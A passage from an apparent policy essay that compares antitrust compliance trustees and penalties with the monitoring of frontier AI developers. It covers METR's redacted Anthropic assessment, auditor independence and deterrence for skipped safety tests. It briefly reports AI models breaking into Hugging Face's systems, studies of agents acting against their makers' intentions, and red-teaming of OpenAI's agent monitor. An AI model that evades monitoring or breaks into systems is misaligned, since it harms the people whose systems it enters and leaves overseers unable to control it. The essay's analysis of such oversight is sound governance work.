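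Wolters Kluwer reports that companies appointed trustees in about half of the purely behavioural commitment cases, the vast majority of the mixed ones and all the structural ones. That makes roughly 30 of the 51 commitment decisions in the 2025 study. No trustee monitored Microsoft's promise to offer Windows users a choice of browsers, which the company was fined in 2013 for breaking. The British authority also uses trustees, for instance to monitor Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace tracking cookies in its Chrome browser.

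Purely behavioural cases have the fewest trustees, which is odd because a rule about conduct needs checking for as long as it applies, while a company can sell a power station only once and anyone can see who owns it afterwards. Part of the reason is probably that the Commission already had a routine for supervising sales in merger cases. Arenas lists some powers that the 2025 study recommends giving the Commission whenever there is a trustee, including asking for several candidates, having the final say on which one the company appoints, and replacing a trustee quickly.

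### The 2007 Microsoft judgment

The Commission can get a trustee of this kind only if the company agrees. The EU's lower court made this clear in September 2007, when it ruled on Microsoft's challenge to the 2004 prohibition decision.

That decision provided for a trustee to oversee Microsoft's duty to share technical information with rivals. The trustee was to have access to Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code, and Microsoft would pay for the work. In October 2005 the Commission chose Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from a list of candidates Microsoft had proposed. Two months later Barrett reported that programmers could not work from the documents Microsoft had supplied, which he called "totally unfit" for their purpose.

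The court upheld most of the 2004 decision, including the fine of €497 million, but annulled the part about the trustee for two reasons. EU law gives the Commission powers to demand information and inspect offices, and the Commission has to use those powers itself. The court said the Commission could have asked an outside expert for advice, but this trustee could investigate on its own initiative or at the request of a rival, with no time limit. The court also found no rule that allowed the Commission to make a company pay for the supervision of an order against it.

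The Commission has not included a trustee in a prohibition decision since. It can still hire experts with its own money. After its 2017 decision against Google's shopping service, which Google had contested, it advertised a contract worth up to €10 million for technical help in checking compliance. Amazon, which settled its case, instead pays for a trustee who works inside the company.

A negotiated promise can therefore allow closer supervision than an order, because a company can consent to an inspection that the authority has no power to impose. In *Alrosa*, the Court similarly let the Commission accept more than it could have ordered. The study regards this gap in supervision as a defect in the law on prohibition decisions and argues that the Commission should be able to charge companies for monitoring under those decisions too.

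The judgment is mildly encouraging for AI companies. No American authority could order a frontier developer to admit a permanent monitor merely because the developer signed the accord, but a developer can agree to one without any new law. However, an AI company that admits a monitor under a voluntary pledge can later withdraw its consent, whereas a company cannot do so once the Commission has adopted a commitment decision. Keeping the trustee out would then itself be a breach punishable by a fine.

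### The Technical Committee

In the United States, Microsoft accepted a different kind of monitor, a Technical Committee of three experts in software design. A consent decree set up the committee. A federal judge entered the decree in November 2002 to settle the main part of the government's case against Microsoft, which was about how the company had protected its Windows monopoly from rival software such as the Netscape browser.

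The Department of Justice and the states that had joined the settlement chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The court then appointed all three. No one who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve, and members had to agree not to do such work for two years after leaving. Microsoft paid their fees and expenses on terms the government approved.

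The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus. It could interview employees, copy documents and study Windows source code. It took complaints from other companies and reported to the government every six months, or as soon as it found a violation. It could hire staff with the government's approval, and over the years it built a team of dozens, mostly engineers.

The committee's most important work concerned communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers. Microsoft had to document these protocols and license them to other companies. The committee's engineers tested the documentation by trying to write software from it and recorded every point where this failed. They found so many faults that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation, and the parties extended that part of the decree by two years. After further extensions, the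 decree, which was supposed to last five years, ran until May 2011.

The committee was good at finding problems, and the government could use its findings to get more time and better documents. It is less clear that the committee helped competition, since Microsoft took years to produce usable documents and Windows still ran on the great majority of personal computers when the decree expired. But the committee's three experts had to check whether Microsoft followed the decree, and they could not fix gaps in the decree itself.

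The terms also contained a trade-off that matters for AI. The government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and the committee's members could not testify or speak publicly about their work. To prove a violation, the government would have had to collect the evidence again itself. In return, Microsoft's engineers could talk more freely to the committee than to a prosecutor. The public learned about the committee's work mainly from the status reports that the government and Microsoft filed with the court.

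### The accord's auditors

The 2026 accord settles very little about the auditors that its signatories have agreed to hire by the end of December.

| | EU monitoring trustee | US Technical Committee | Auditor under the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company proposes; the Commission approves and can name its own candidate | The government chose one member, Microsoft one, and those two the third | The company hires whom it likes |
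| Payment | The company | Microsoft, on terms the government approved | Not specified, presumably the company |
| Access | Records, staff, sites and technical information, as needed | The same, plus the source code | Not specified |
| Reports to | The Commission | The Department of Justice and the states | A committee of the company's own board |
| Publication | Usually none | None by the members; the parties filed public status reports | Not required |

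In both antitrust models, the monitor worked for the authority, although the company paid. The accord's auditor works for the company and reports to a board committee, whose members also have a duty to shareholders. The committee does not have to tell the government's task force what the auditor found, and the company is free to choose a different auditor next year.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls and ask it to examine only the controls that work best. The favourable report would be accurate about those controls, but customers might think it covered the whole system. Desai would require assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties and explain their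 methods, and would have an independent reviewer check the quality of their work.

Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so these rules would bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor who would gain business, argues openly that a credible audit market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is reasonable, because a company will be tempted to choose a two-week audit over a six-month one at ten times the price, and if both count equally, careful firms will lose customers.

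But accreditation can also keep out capable competitors. The people who know most about testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour often work at small nonprofits that have never audited a company's accounts or certified its data security. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and professional auditors each lack some of the other's knowledge. If the existing audit firms wrote the entry requirements, they might well require the skills they already have.

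Financial auditing shows why the rules on conflicts of interest should come first. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Andersen was fully qualified, but it had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. The AI accord provides for neither a ban of this kind nor a body to inspect auditors.

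### METR inside Anthropic

The best example so far of outside monitoring at a frontier AI company began before the accord. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

A company whose models help build their successors may progress faster than anyone can check the results, which is a safety concern. METR reviewed internal data on test scores, training, computing power and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

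Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. By comparison, the Technical Committee had dozens of people for most of a decade to supervise a much older and better understood kind of software.

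METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had reserved the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could therefore list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress (the gains from better methods using the same computing power) and details of what might slow the company down. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

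METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine the evidence. Another team might have reached a different figure from the same data, but no other team can repeat the analysis.

### What METR could and could not do

METR's work did produce a finding that readers of public documents could not have reached. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models and shared a fuller private version with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one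 of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it leaves a different impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a finding that no scorecard based on public documents could have established.

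METR had also disagreed with Anthropic publicly in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of an earlier risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the argument relied on a survey that included too few staff and asked questions that were too vague.

These findings count against the harshest charge by METR's critics but do not fully answer it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that the company could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the legal independence test for accountants.

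The assessment involved one conflict of interest of the kind that trustee contracts are meant to prevent. A member of METR's team had talked with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was a sensible response after the fact, but a rule like the Microsoft decree's would have barred the person from taking the job for two years. Such a rule would be burdensome in AI safety, where relatively few people have the skills and most of the well-paid jobs are at the companies under review.

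Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and halfway through the project it cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. Under an EU commitment decision that covered the subject, a company that dropped the check would have risked a fine. METR also noted that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. A trustee has less reason to worry about this, because the company cannot end the trustee's mandate alone.

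Trustees also stay on to check whether problems get fixed. In 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones they found that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified the fixes.

Anthropic has since moved closer to the trustee model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It also mentioned its pledge in the accord to work with external auditors. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the team's six members work on company hardware with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic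 says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is also talking to Hugging Face, which has more reason than most to examine AI companies closely because OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

Under these terms, Anthropic's monitor has better access than the accord requires and depends less on fees than an EU trustee does. METR also publishes its conclusions, which trustees rarely do. But Anthropic still chooses the monitor and decides how long it stays.

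### Who should read the redacted evidence

Anthropic has a better argument for secrecy than most companies that appeal to trade secrets. It said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. If faster AI research is the danger, publishing a detailed account of what speeds it up could make the danger worse. Some information about models could also help criminals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation.

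The same information is also valuable to Anthropic. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions on both grounds and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, cut a given passage because publishing it would endanger the public or because it would help a competitor win customers.

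Companies do not always keep this much out of a report. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their makers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), except where the report noted otherwise, the companies withheld no information important to its conclusions. For that study, METR asked less about how the companies improve their models, so they probably had less to hide.

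Another objection is scientific. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Financial auditors can keep a client's books confidential because everyone knows which rules they applied. An AI evaluator has to invent part of the method, and other researchers can improve it only if they see the evidence.

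Antitrust authorities also have to protect secrets, but they don't let the company decide what the authority may know. A company can ask the Commission to remove business secrets from a decision before publishing it. If they disagree, a hearing officer independent of the investigating team decides, and the company can challenge that ruling in court. The Commission has already read the full text. The public may see less than it would like, but it doesn't have to rely on a single reviewer whose future access depends on the company's permission.

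An AI company could adopt the same division. METR or another evaluator would write a complete report and a public version, and the complete report would also go to a government body that can keep it confidential. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious candidate, because it already examines unreleased models under agreements with the companies. Someone other than the company would settle disputes over redactions. This would not answer Cotra's objection, since most researchers still could not see the evidence, but a second group of experts could see it and disagree with the evaluator.

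Anthropic would take some risk by agreeing, because a secret is more likely to leak when more people read it, and a government expert may later take a job at a rival. An administration that praises the industry for policing itself might also file the report and do nothing, although it would then find it harder to say that nobody had warned it.

Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows. That would give the evidence to readers the company did not choose, but only once and only for one company. Bills before Congress would go further by placing evaluators inside AI companies.

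The contracts that the companies are about to sign with their auditors could include most of the terms that distinguish a trustee from an auditor. A company could offer the government's task force two or three candidates and let it choose. It could have the auditor send its findings to the task force and the board on the same day, and agree not to replace the auditor without the task force's consent. The contract could also require the auditor to say publicly when the company has refused a request or withheld important evidence, as METR was able to do about the redactions. The company could still break the contract, but the task force or the public would find out.

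## How breaches are found and punished

Finding a breach changes little unless someone penalizes the company for it. The European Commission penalized Microsoft for breaking a promise about web browsers. Microsoft had been in breach for more than a year before anyone told the Commission.

### Microsoft's missing choice screen

In 2007 Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, complained that Microsoft was building its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows. Microsoft settled the case in December 2009 by agreeing to show European Windows users a "choice screen" for five years, from which they could install a rival browser. The screen went live in March 2010, and by November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to *Antitrust* (2013), a European Commission press release.

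In May 2011 Microsoft released Service Pack 1, a bundle of updates for Windows 7, without the choice screen. The company later blamed a technical error. At the end of 2011, Microsoft told the Commission it was keeping its commitment, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert*. Rivals reported the problem in July 2012. By then the screen had been missing for 14 months, almost a quarter of the five-year term, and about 15.3 million users had gone without it.

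The Commission had no trustee in place, so it relied on Microsoft's reports. Capital FM's *EU fines Microsoft 561mn euros on web browser choice* (2013) reported that when journalists asked why the Commission had noticed nothing, Competition Commissioner Almunia answered that "the monitoring trustee was Microsoft" and that officials had been "perhaps more naive" in 2009. Microsoft may well have believed its own report. If the people who write a report don't check the product, they can misinform an authority without lying.

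The Commission opened an investigation in July 2012, sent formal objections in October and fined Microsoft €561 million in March 2013. It treated the breach as serious because the screen was central to the settlement and so many users never saw it. It also gave Microsoft credit for admitting the facts and helping the investigation.

The fine comes to about €37 for each affected user. It was 1.02% of Microsoft's turnover, and the Commission could have fined up to 10%, or about €5.5 billion (€360 per user). The fine was still probably much larger than Microsoft's gain, since browsers are free and an extra user brings in perhaps a few euros a year from search advertising. Carrier Management reported that the board had also cut chief executive Steve Ballmer's bonus, partly because of the lapse.

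Microsoft still appears to be the only company the Commission has fined for breaking an antitrust commitment decision, although the Commission had adopted 51 such decisions by the end of 2022. (Microsoft's fines of €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008, the second of which a court later reduced, were for not complying with the 2004 prohibition decision.) The lack of other fines for broken commitments could mean that companies nearly always comply, or that the Commission misses most breaches. The 2025 study of EU remedies gives some support to the first explanation, because companies had carried out most of the negotiated remedies it examined. But those were prominent cases, in which companies may be more careful to comply.

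### Live Nation and the silent venues

Browser makers had a strong reason to report Microsoft because they lost users whenever the browser choice screen failed to appear. In the US case against Live Nation, however, the people who saw the alleged breaches depended on the company for their income.

In 2010, Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States, merged with Ticketmaster, the largest seller of tickets for major venues. The Justice Department expected the merged company to use its concerts to win ticketing contracts. It allowed the merger under a ten-year consent decree that barred Live Nation from withholding shows, or threatening to, because a venue had chosen another ticketing company.

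The Justice Department's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) alleged violations at six venues between 2012 and March 2019. Live Nation had planned three or four shows a year at one of them, but staged none in the year after the venue chose a competitor to sell its tickets. An executive at another venue recalled Ticketmaster's president warning that the response to choosing a competitor would be "nuclear", and adding that he would deny having said it. Live Nation denied the allegations.

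The department did not name the venues in its motion because it wanted to protect those that had given evidence. The venues' fear of retaliation helps explain why seven years passed between the first alleged violation and the motion. AEG (2026), a rival in both concerts and ticketing, told the department in a public comment that venues had reason to keep quiet, because Ticketmaster shared its fee income with them and a venue that complained might lose its Live Nation shows. AEG wants the court to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation, so it has an interest in describing the decree as hopeless, but the department's own caution about naming venues supports its account of their fear.

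The two sides agreed to amend the decree in January 2020, so the court never had to rule on whether Live Nation had broken it. The amendment tried to repair both detection and punishment:

- The decree would run five and a half years longer, to the end of 2025, so that most venues would negotiate at least one ticketing contract under its protection.
- An independent monitor would investigate and report, and Live Nation would appoint a compliance officer and protect whistleblowers.
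- Live Nation would tell every venue, at the start of any ticketing negotiation, that it could take complaints to the department without informing the company.
- The department would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not, and could bring a case up to four years after the decree ended.
- Live Nation would pay $1 million for each violation, plus $3 million for the department's costs.

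The Justice Department put Live Nation's 2018 revenue at about $10.8 billion. At that rate, the company took in $1 million every 49 minutes.

In May 2024 the department and a group of states sued Live Nation for monopolisation and asked for a structural remedy. They said in their complaint that the decree had "failed to restrain" the company from breaking other antitrust laws, as Bloomberg Law's *US Sues to Break Up Live Nation, Ticketmaster ‘Monopoly’* reported. The trial began in March 2026. The department settled days later, but most of the states refused to join it and continued the case. In April the jury found for them and put the overcharge at $1.72 per ticket. The jury was deciding whether Live Nation had broken antitrust law, not whether it had violated the decrees, so AEG goes too far in treating the verdict as proof of both.

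Neither the settlement nor the verdict is final. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reports that in late November the judge was still considering whether the settlement was in the public interest, and Live Nation's motions against the verdict were pending. If the verdict stands, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, where the states will ask the judge to make Live Nation sell Ticketmaster. Appeals could last into 2028.

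Under the proposed settlement, Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster and accept eight more years of rules on its conduct. The penalty would rise to $5 million per violation. AEG points out that the company now has annual revenue of more than $25 billion, so it would take in that much in less than two hours. The Justice Department argues that its deal would help artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*.

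An authority also has to be willing to use its powers. ABC News' *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO* (2026) reports that the president and Live Nation's chief executive discussed the lawsuit in February, weeks before the department settled. The company's lawyers said the two men had not discussed "substantive terms". Even if that is true, a company that can take its case to the president has less reason to fear the maximum penalty.

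### When a breach pays

Reporting on the Microsoft fine, Bruegel explained that fines deter companies if what they expect to gain from breaking the rules is less than what they expect to lose. For a broken commitment, a company that cares only about money will comply if:

*gain from the breach < chance of being caught and fined × fine*

Suppose Microsoft had earned €50 million (an invented figure) from the missing choice screen, or a little over €3 per affected user. With a fine of €561 million, the breach would have paid off only if the chance of being caught was below about 9%.

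| Chance of being caught and fined | Average cost of a €561 million fine | Smallest fine that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €281 million | €100 million |
| 10% | €56 million | €500 million |
| 5% | €28 million | €1 billion |
| 1% | €6 million | €5 billion |
| 0.5% | €3 million | €10 billion |

The fine needed to deter a breach doubles each time the chance of being caught halves. If that chance were 1%, the Commission would need almost the whole €5.5 billion that the law allowed it to fine Microsoft. At 0.5%, no lawful fine would be enough. An authority that detects few breaches therefore can't compensate by threatening larger fines, because it soon reaches the legal limit, and courts may refuse to approve an enormous fine for a modest breach.

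Early discovery also helps deter breaches because it reduces the gain. In this example, Microsoft earns about €3.6 million a month from the missing screen. A trustee who noticed the breach after six months would have cut the gain from €50 million to about €21 million, and a fine of €561 million would then deter the breach even if the chance of being caught were 4%.

The penalty Live Nation faced was small as well as unlikely. If the Justice Department had learned of one threat in five, a $1 million penalty would have cost the company an average of $200,000 per threat. A multi-year contract to sell a major arena's tickets is almost certainly worth more. The department could also bring a contempt case, but the $1 million was the only part of the risk whose size Live Nation knew in advance.

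A structural remedy reduces what a company can gain from a breach. *Structural vs. Behavioral Remedies* (Maier-Rigaud and Loertscher, 2020) repeats a common criticism of behavioural remedies, that they leave a company's incentives essentially unchanged. Because Live Nation owns Ticketmaster, it can profit from punishing a venue that leaves Ticketmaster. If it sold Ticketmaster to an independent buyer, most of that profit would disappear, and the department would have much less to detect.

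Companies also break promises by accident, as Microsoft says it did, but they decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. Suppose an annual check of every Windows version would cost €1 million and reduce the chance of a missing choice screen from 5% to 1%. If the Commission catches half of all breaches, the check saves Microsoft about €11 million in expected fines, far more than it costs. If the Commission catches one in twenty, the saving falls to €1.1 million, barely more than the cost. Weak detection therefore encourages carelessness as well as deliberate breaches.

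### A skipped safety test

An AI company might promise to spend two weeks testing every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, then skip the test for one model when a competitor is about to release a similar one. That model would still go on sale and work as advertised.

Customers would not notice a skipped safety test, since the product is the same with or without it. A rival would see only that the model came out early, which has many innocent explanations. The only evidence would be a missing file inside the company. Microsoft's breach of its browser choice screen commitment was visible on millions of computers, and it still took 14 months for a report to reach the Commission.

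A skipped safety test might come to light if someone later used the model to help build a weapon and carried out an attack. Investigators would have to connect the attack to the model, and the model to the skipped test. More likely, nothing would happen, because most models released without a test would have passed it. The managers would then conclude that they had been right to skip it, and would find it easier to skip the next one.

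Suppose releasing the model two weeks early is worth $100 million to the company, and an authority could fine it 10% of its $20 billion turnover, or $2 billion. Skipping the test pays if the chance of being caught is below 5%. If the company estimates the chance at 2%, the expected fine is $40 million, and only a fine of more than $5 billion would deter it.

If an inspector picked a quarter of all releases at random and asked for the test records, a wholly skipped test would have at least a 25% chance of discovery, and any fine above $400 million would be enough to deter it. This modest amount of inspection would let the authority threaten a fifth of the maximum fine instead of two and a half times the maximum. The inspector would need records that are hard to fake, such as computing logs that show when the test ran and on which model.

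Random checks are less effective at catching a test that the company runs badly. Staff could give the model too few attempts at a task, or stop as soon as the results look reassuring. An inspector would have to understand the test to notice. The company could also reply that experts disagree about how to run it, so an inspector would be less likely to prove a breach than to suspect one.

The company could also reduce what it gains by skipping the test. If it promised to wait at least two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whatever the test showed, skipping the test would save some money but no time. Someone would also have to check that the company waited, but one date is easier to verify than the quality of a test.

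### Harm that no fine can undo

All these calculations assume that the authority can set a fine high enough to matter and collect it afterwards. Critics of after-the-fact penalties can reasonably say that it can do neither for the worst AI risks.

Antitrust authorities can often repair at least part of the damage from a broken promise. Almunia said Microsoft had indicated that it would make up the lost 14 months, and the Justice Department extended Live Nation's decree so that venues would get the protection they had missed. A later remedy doesn't win back every user a browser maker lost or let a venue stage last year's concerts, but it does provide the missed period of protection. If a broken AI safety pledge led to an epidemic, two more years of safety testing would not help the people who had died.

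Fines also deter less when the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it considers only its own losses, it will spend no more than that on prevention. Raising the legal maximum for fines wouldn't change this, because the company would already be bankrupt.

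Even this overstates the pressure on the people who decide. A chief executive may have left by the time the harm appears, and may sincerely believe that there is no risk of disaster and so not fear the penalty for causing one.

This is a strong argument against relying on penalties for harm, but a weaker one against penalties for skipping a precaution. Police fine drivers for speeding whether or not they hit anyone. The Commission fined Microsoft for leaving out the choice screen, without having to prove how many people would have chosen another browser. An authority could likewise fine an AI developer for a skipped test, long before any disaster and while the company can still pay. Managers would learn from repeated fines that skipping tests is expensive.

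That reply depends on somebody finding the skipped test, so the inspector's random checks matter more than the size of the fine. It also depends on the test being good enough to detect the dangerous ability, which inspecting the records cannot guarantee.

A government could instead require companies to get its approval before they take the risky step. Competition authorities already do this with large mergers, which companies have to report in advance and may not complete until the authority has cleared them or a waiting period has passed. An AI developer would have to submit its test results to get permission to release a model, so a missing test would delay the release rather than go unnoticed. The authority would still need fines for companies that go ahead without permission, but a public release is easy to detect.

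Requiring approval before release has drawbacks even when it works. A useful model may reach hospitals or researchers months late, and a small agency would have to judge systems that their own makers don't fully understand. Approval at release may also come too late. The AI break-ins earlier in 2026 came from test environments, so an approval rule would have prevented them only if it covered companies' internal tests. Officials can also make the wrong decision. The Justice Department could have challenged Live Nation's merger before it happened, but allowed it in exchange for promises.

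Whistleblowers can help authorities learn what happens inside a company before a release, which neither fines nor approvals reach. Several people would probably know about a skipped test, including the staff who had prepared it and the manager who cancelled it. If one of them told an authority before the release, the authority could still ask for the test.

Like the venues, these employees know what happened and depend on the company for much of their income, often including shares that will be worth more if the release goes well. The amended Live Nation decree required the company to tell employees every year that they could report violations to the monitor without reprisal, and to release venues from any contractual duty to tell the company about their complaints. An AI company could start by giving its staff and outside testers the same release from their confidentiality agreements.

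Formal protection may not be enough, because a company can punish people in ways that are hard to prove. Live Nation could say that it booked a show elsewhere because the other hall suited the artist better, and an AI company can say that it passed someone over for promotion because a colleague was stronger. Rewards can offset some of that risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in larger cases. On a fine of $400 million, that would be at least $40 million, enough to replace most people's career earnings. But if breaking a pledge carries no fine, a reward based on a share of the fine would be zero, and the employee would take the risk without compensation.

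## Changing or ending a commitment when the technology changes

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can avoid breaking it by getting it changed. Sometimes the change is justified, because a rule written for one generation of technology may be useless or even harmful in the next. Under competition law, the authority decides when a commitment is outdated, while AI companies decide this for their own pledges.

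### The legal tests

In the EU, a company can ask the Commission to reopen its case if the facts have materially changed, but it has to keep its commitments until the Commission agrees. For example, the Commission ended Deutsche Bahn's commitments early.

Under British law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies separate tests for changing, ending and reopening a commitment. It may accept a change if the new text would address its current concerns. It may release a company from a commitment if the company asks, or if it has reasonable grounds for believing that its concerns no longer arise. Under its guidance, it will generally require those grounds even when the company asks. It must publish a notice and consider the comments before releasing a company. It can resume its investigation if circumstances have materially changed, or if it suspects a breach or that it was given misleading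 information.

The EU test for reopening is whether the facts have changed, while the British test for release is whether the concern remains. A company can remove a concern by dropping a plan, as Google did in the Privacy Sandbox case, even if nothing else in the market has changed.

### Google's plan to remove cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from another site, usually one run by an advertising company whose content appears on the page. That company can recognise the same browser on a shoe shop's site and a news site, and show the news reader an advertisement for shoes. Many publishers depend on the income from this advertising.

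In January 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser, which accounted for about half or more of all page views in the UK, would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Google planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let the browser help choose and measure advertisements without letting outsiders track people from site to site. But Google also sells advertising, and its rivals would lose their main source of information about people while Google would still have a great deal of data from its own services, such as Search and YouTube.

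The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 after complaints from a campaign group, Marketers for an Open Web. Most of the conduct it was investigating had not happened yet. Google was still designing and testing the tools, so nobody could measure the harm they would do.

In its *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), the CMA said it was concerned that Google might cut off tracking for others while keeping it for itself, design the replacement tools to favour its own advertising business, or leave Chrome users with little say over their data. Google's announcements had already unsettled the market, because publishers could not tell what they would have to work with once the cookies were gone.

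Two further problems resemble those with AI companies' safety frameworks. Google knew far more than anyone else about how it was choosing between designs and how well they worked. Other companies also distrusted what Google said about its intentions, partly because Google could profit from a design that hurt them and partly because nobody independent was checking.

### Rules for a product that was not finished

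The CMA could not prescribe a finished design, so the commitments governed how Google made its decisions. Google (2022) promised to judge its designs by their effects on privacy, competition, publishers, advertisers and users, and by their feasibility and cost. It agreed to publish its timetable early enough for others to adapt, take reasonable suggestions into account, and explain to the CMA every quarter how it had done so. It also promised not to discriminate against rivals in favour of its own advertising products.

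Google had to try to agree with the CMA on how to run any significant test. It also had to publish the results in enough detail for other businesses to judge them. If the two disagreed on how to run a test, the CMA could name the test it preferred. If Google didn't accept that test within 20 working days, the CMA could resume its investigation.

The most important protection was a standstill, which required Google to tell the CMA at least 60 days before removing the cookies and let the CMA extend the wait to 120 days. If the CMA still had concerns when the wait ended, it could reopen the case and impose temporary orders. Google agreed in advance that unresolved concerns would count as a material change of circumstances, so the CMA would not have to argue about the legal test. The definition of removal also covered clearing cookies more often than every 90 days, so Google could not avoid the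 standstill by continuing to allow cookies but constantly deleting them.

This meant that any dispute would take place while the cookies still worked. It did not quite give the CMA a veto, since Google could have gone ahead after 120 days if the CMA had done nothing.

Google added a monitoring trustee to its offer after the first public consultation. It said in *An update on our Privacy Sandbox commitments* that it would apply the commitments worldwide. The CMA approved ING Bank as trustee in March 2022. Six months later it approved a technical expert, the consultancy S-RM, to help the bank understand Google's data flows. The trustee's tasks included reviewing records of how Google had made key design decisions and logs of who had used certain data.

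According to the CMA's case page, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, ING had no concerns to report in its first review, and the CMA had heard of no breaches when it reported on the last quarter of 2024. This is limited evidence of compliance, because Google could not yet have broken several of the duties ING supervised. Those duties limited Google's use of personal data but would start only after Chrome dropped the cookies. The ban on discrimination did apply from the beginning.

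Google sent the CMA a progress report every quarter, with a compliance statement signed by the chief executive or a delegate. The CMA published these reports and, until November 2024, regular assessments of its own. Companies that had depended on blog posts could read what the CMA had objected to and how Google had responded.

However, the CMA could not easily broaden the commitments as the technology changed. In three of its reports, it raised a possible problem with Google Ad Manager, Google's system for selling publishers' advertising space. It later concluded that the problem had always been outside the scope of the case, which was about Chrome. It also could not extend the commitments to the Android version of the Privacy Sandbox, because it had closed the investigation in 2022.

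### Two changes of plan

On 22 July 2024, after four and a half years of preparation, Google announced that it would not remove the cookies and that Chrome would instead ask users whether they wanted to keep them. The CMA said in September that its concerns remained, and it began discussing new terms with Google. Nearly every industry stakeholder who commented wanted the supervision to continue, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*.

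Google and the CMA were still in talks in February 2025. On 22 April, Google also dropped the prompt and kept the existing cookie settings. It asked to be released from its commitments on 7 May, and the CMA proposed in June to release it. Fifteen organisations responded, including advertising technology firms, publishers and trade associations, and all of them opposed the proposal.

One advertising technology firm said it understood that Google had rebuffed the CMA's attempt to update the commitments, and that releasing Google from them would look like capitulation. The CMA replied that those talks had been about the prompt, which was no longer planned.

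The CMA released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025, more than two years before their six-year term was due to end. On the same day, Google announced that it was retiring several of the main Privacy Sandbox tools.

### Whether Google should have been released

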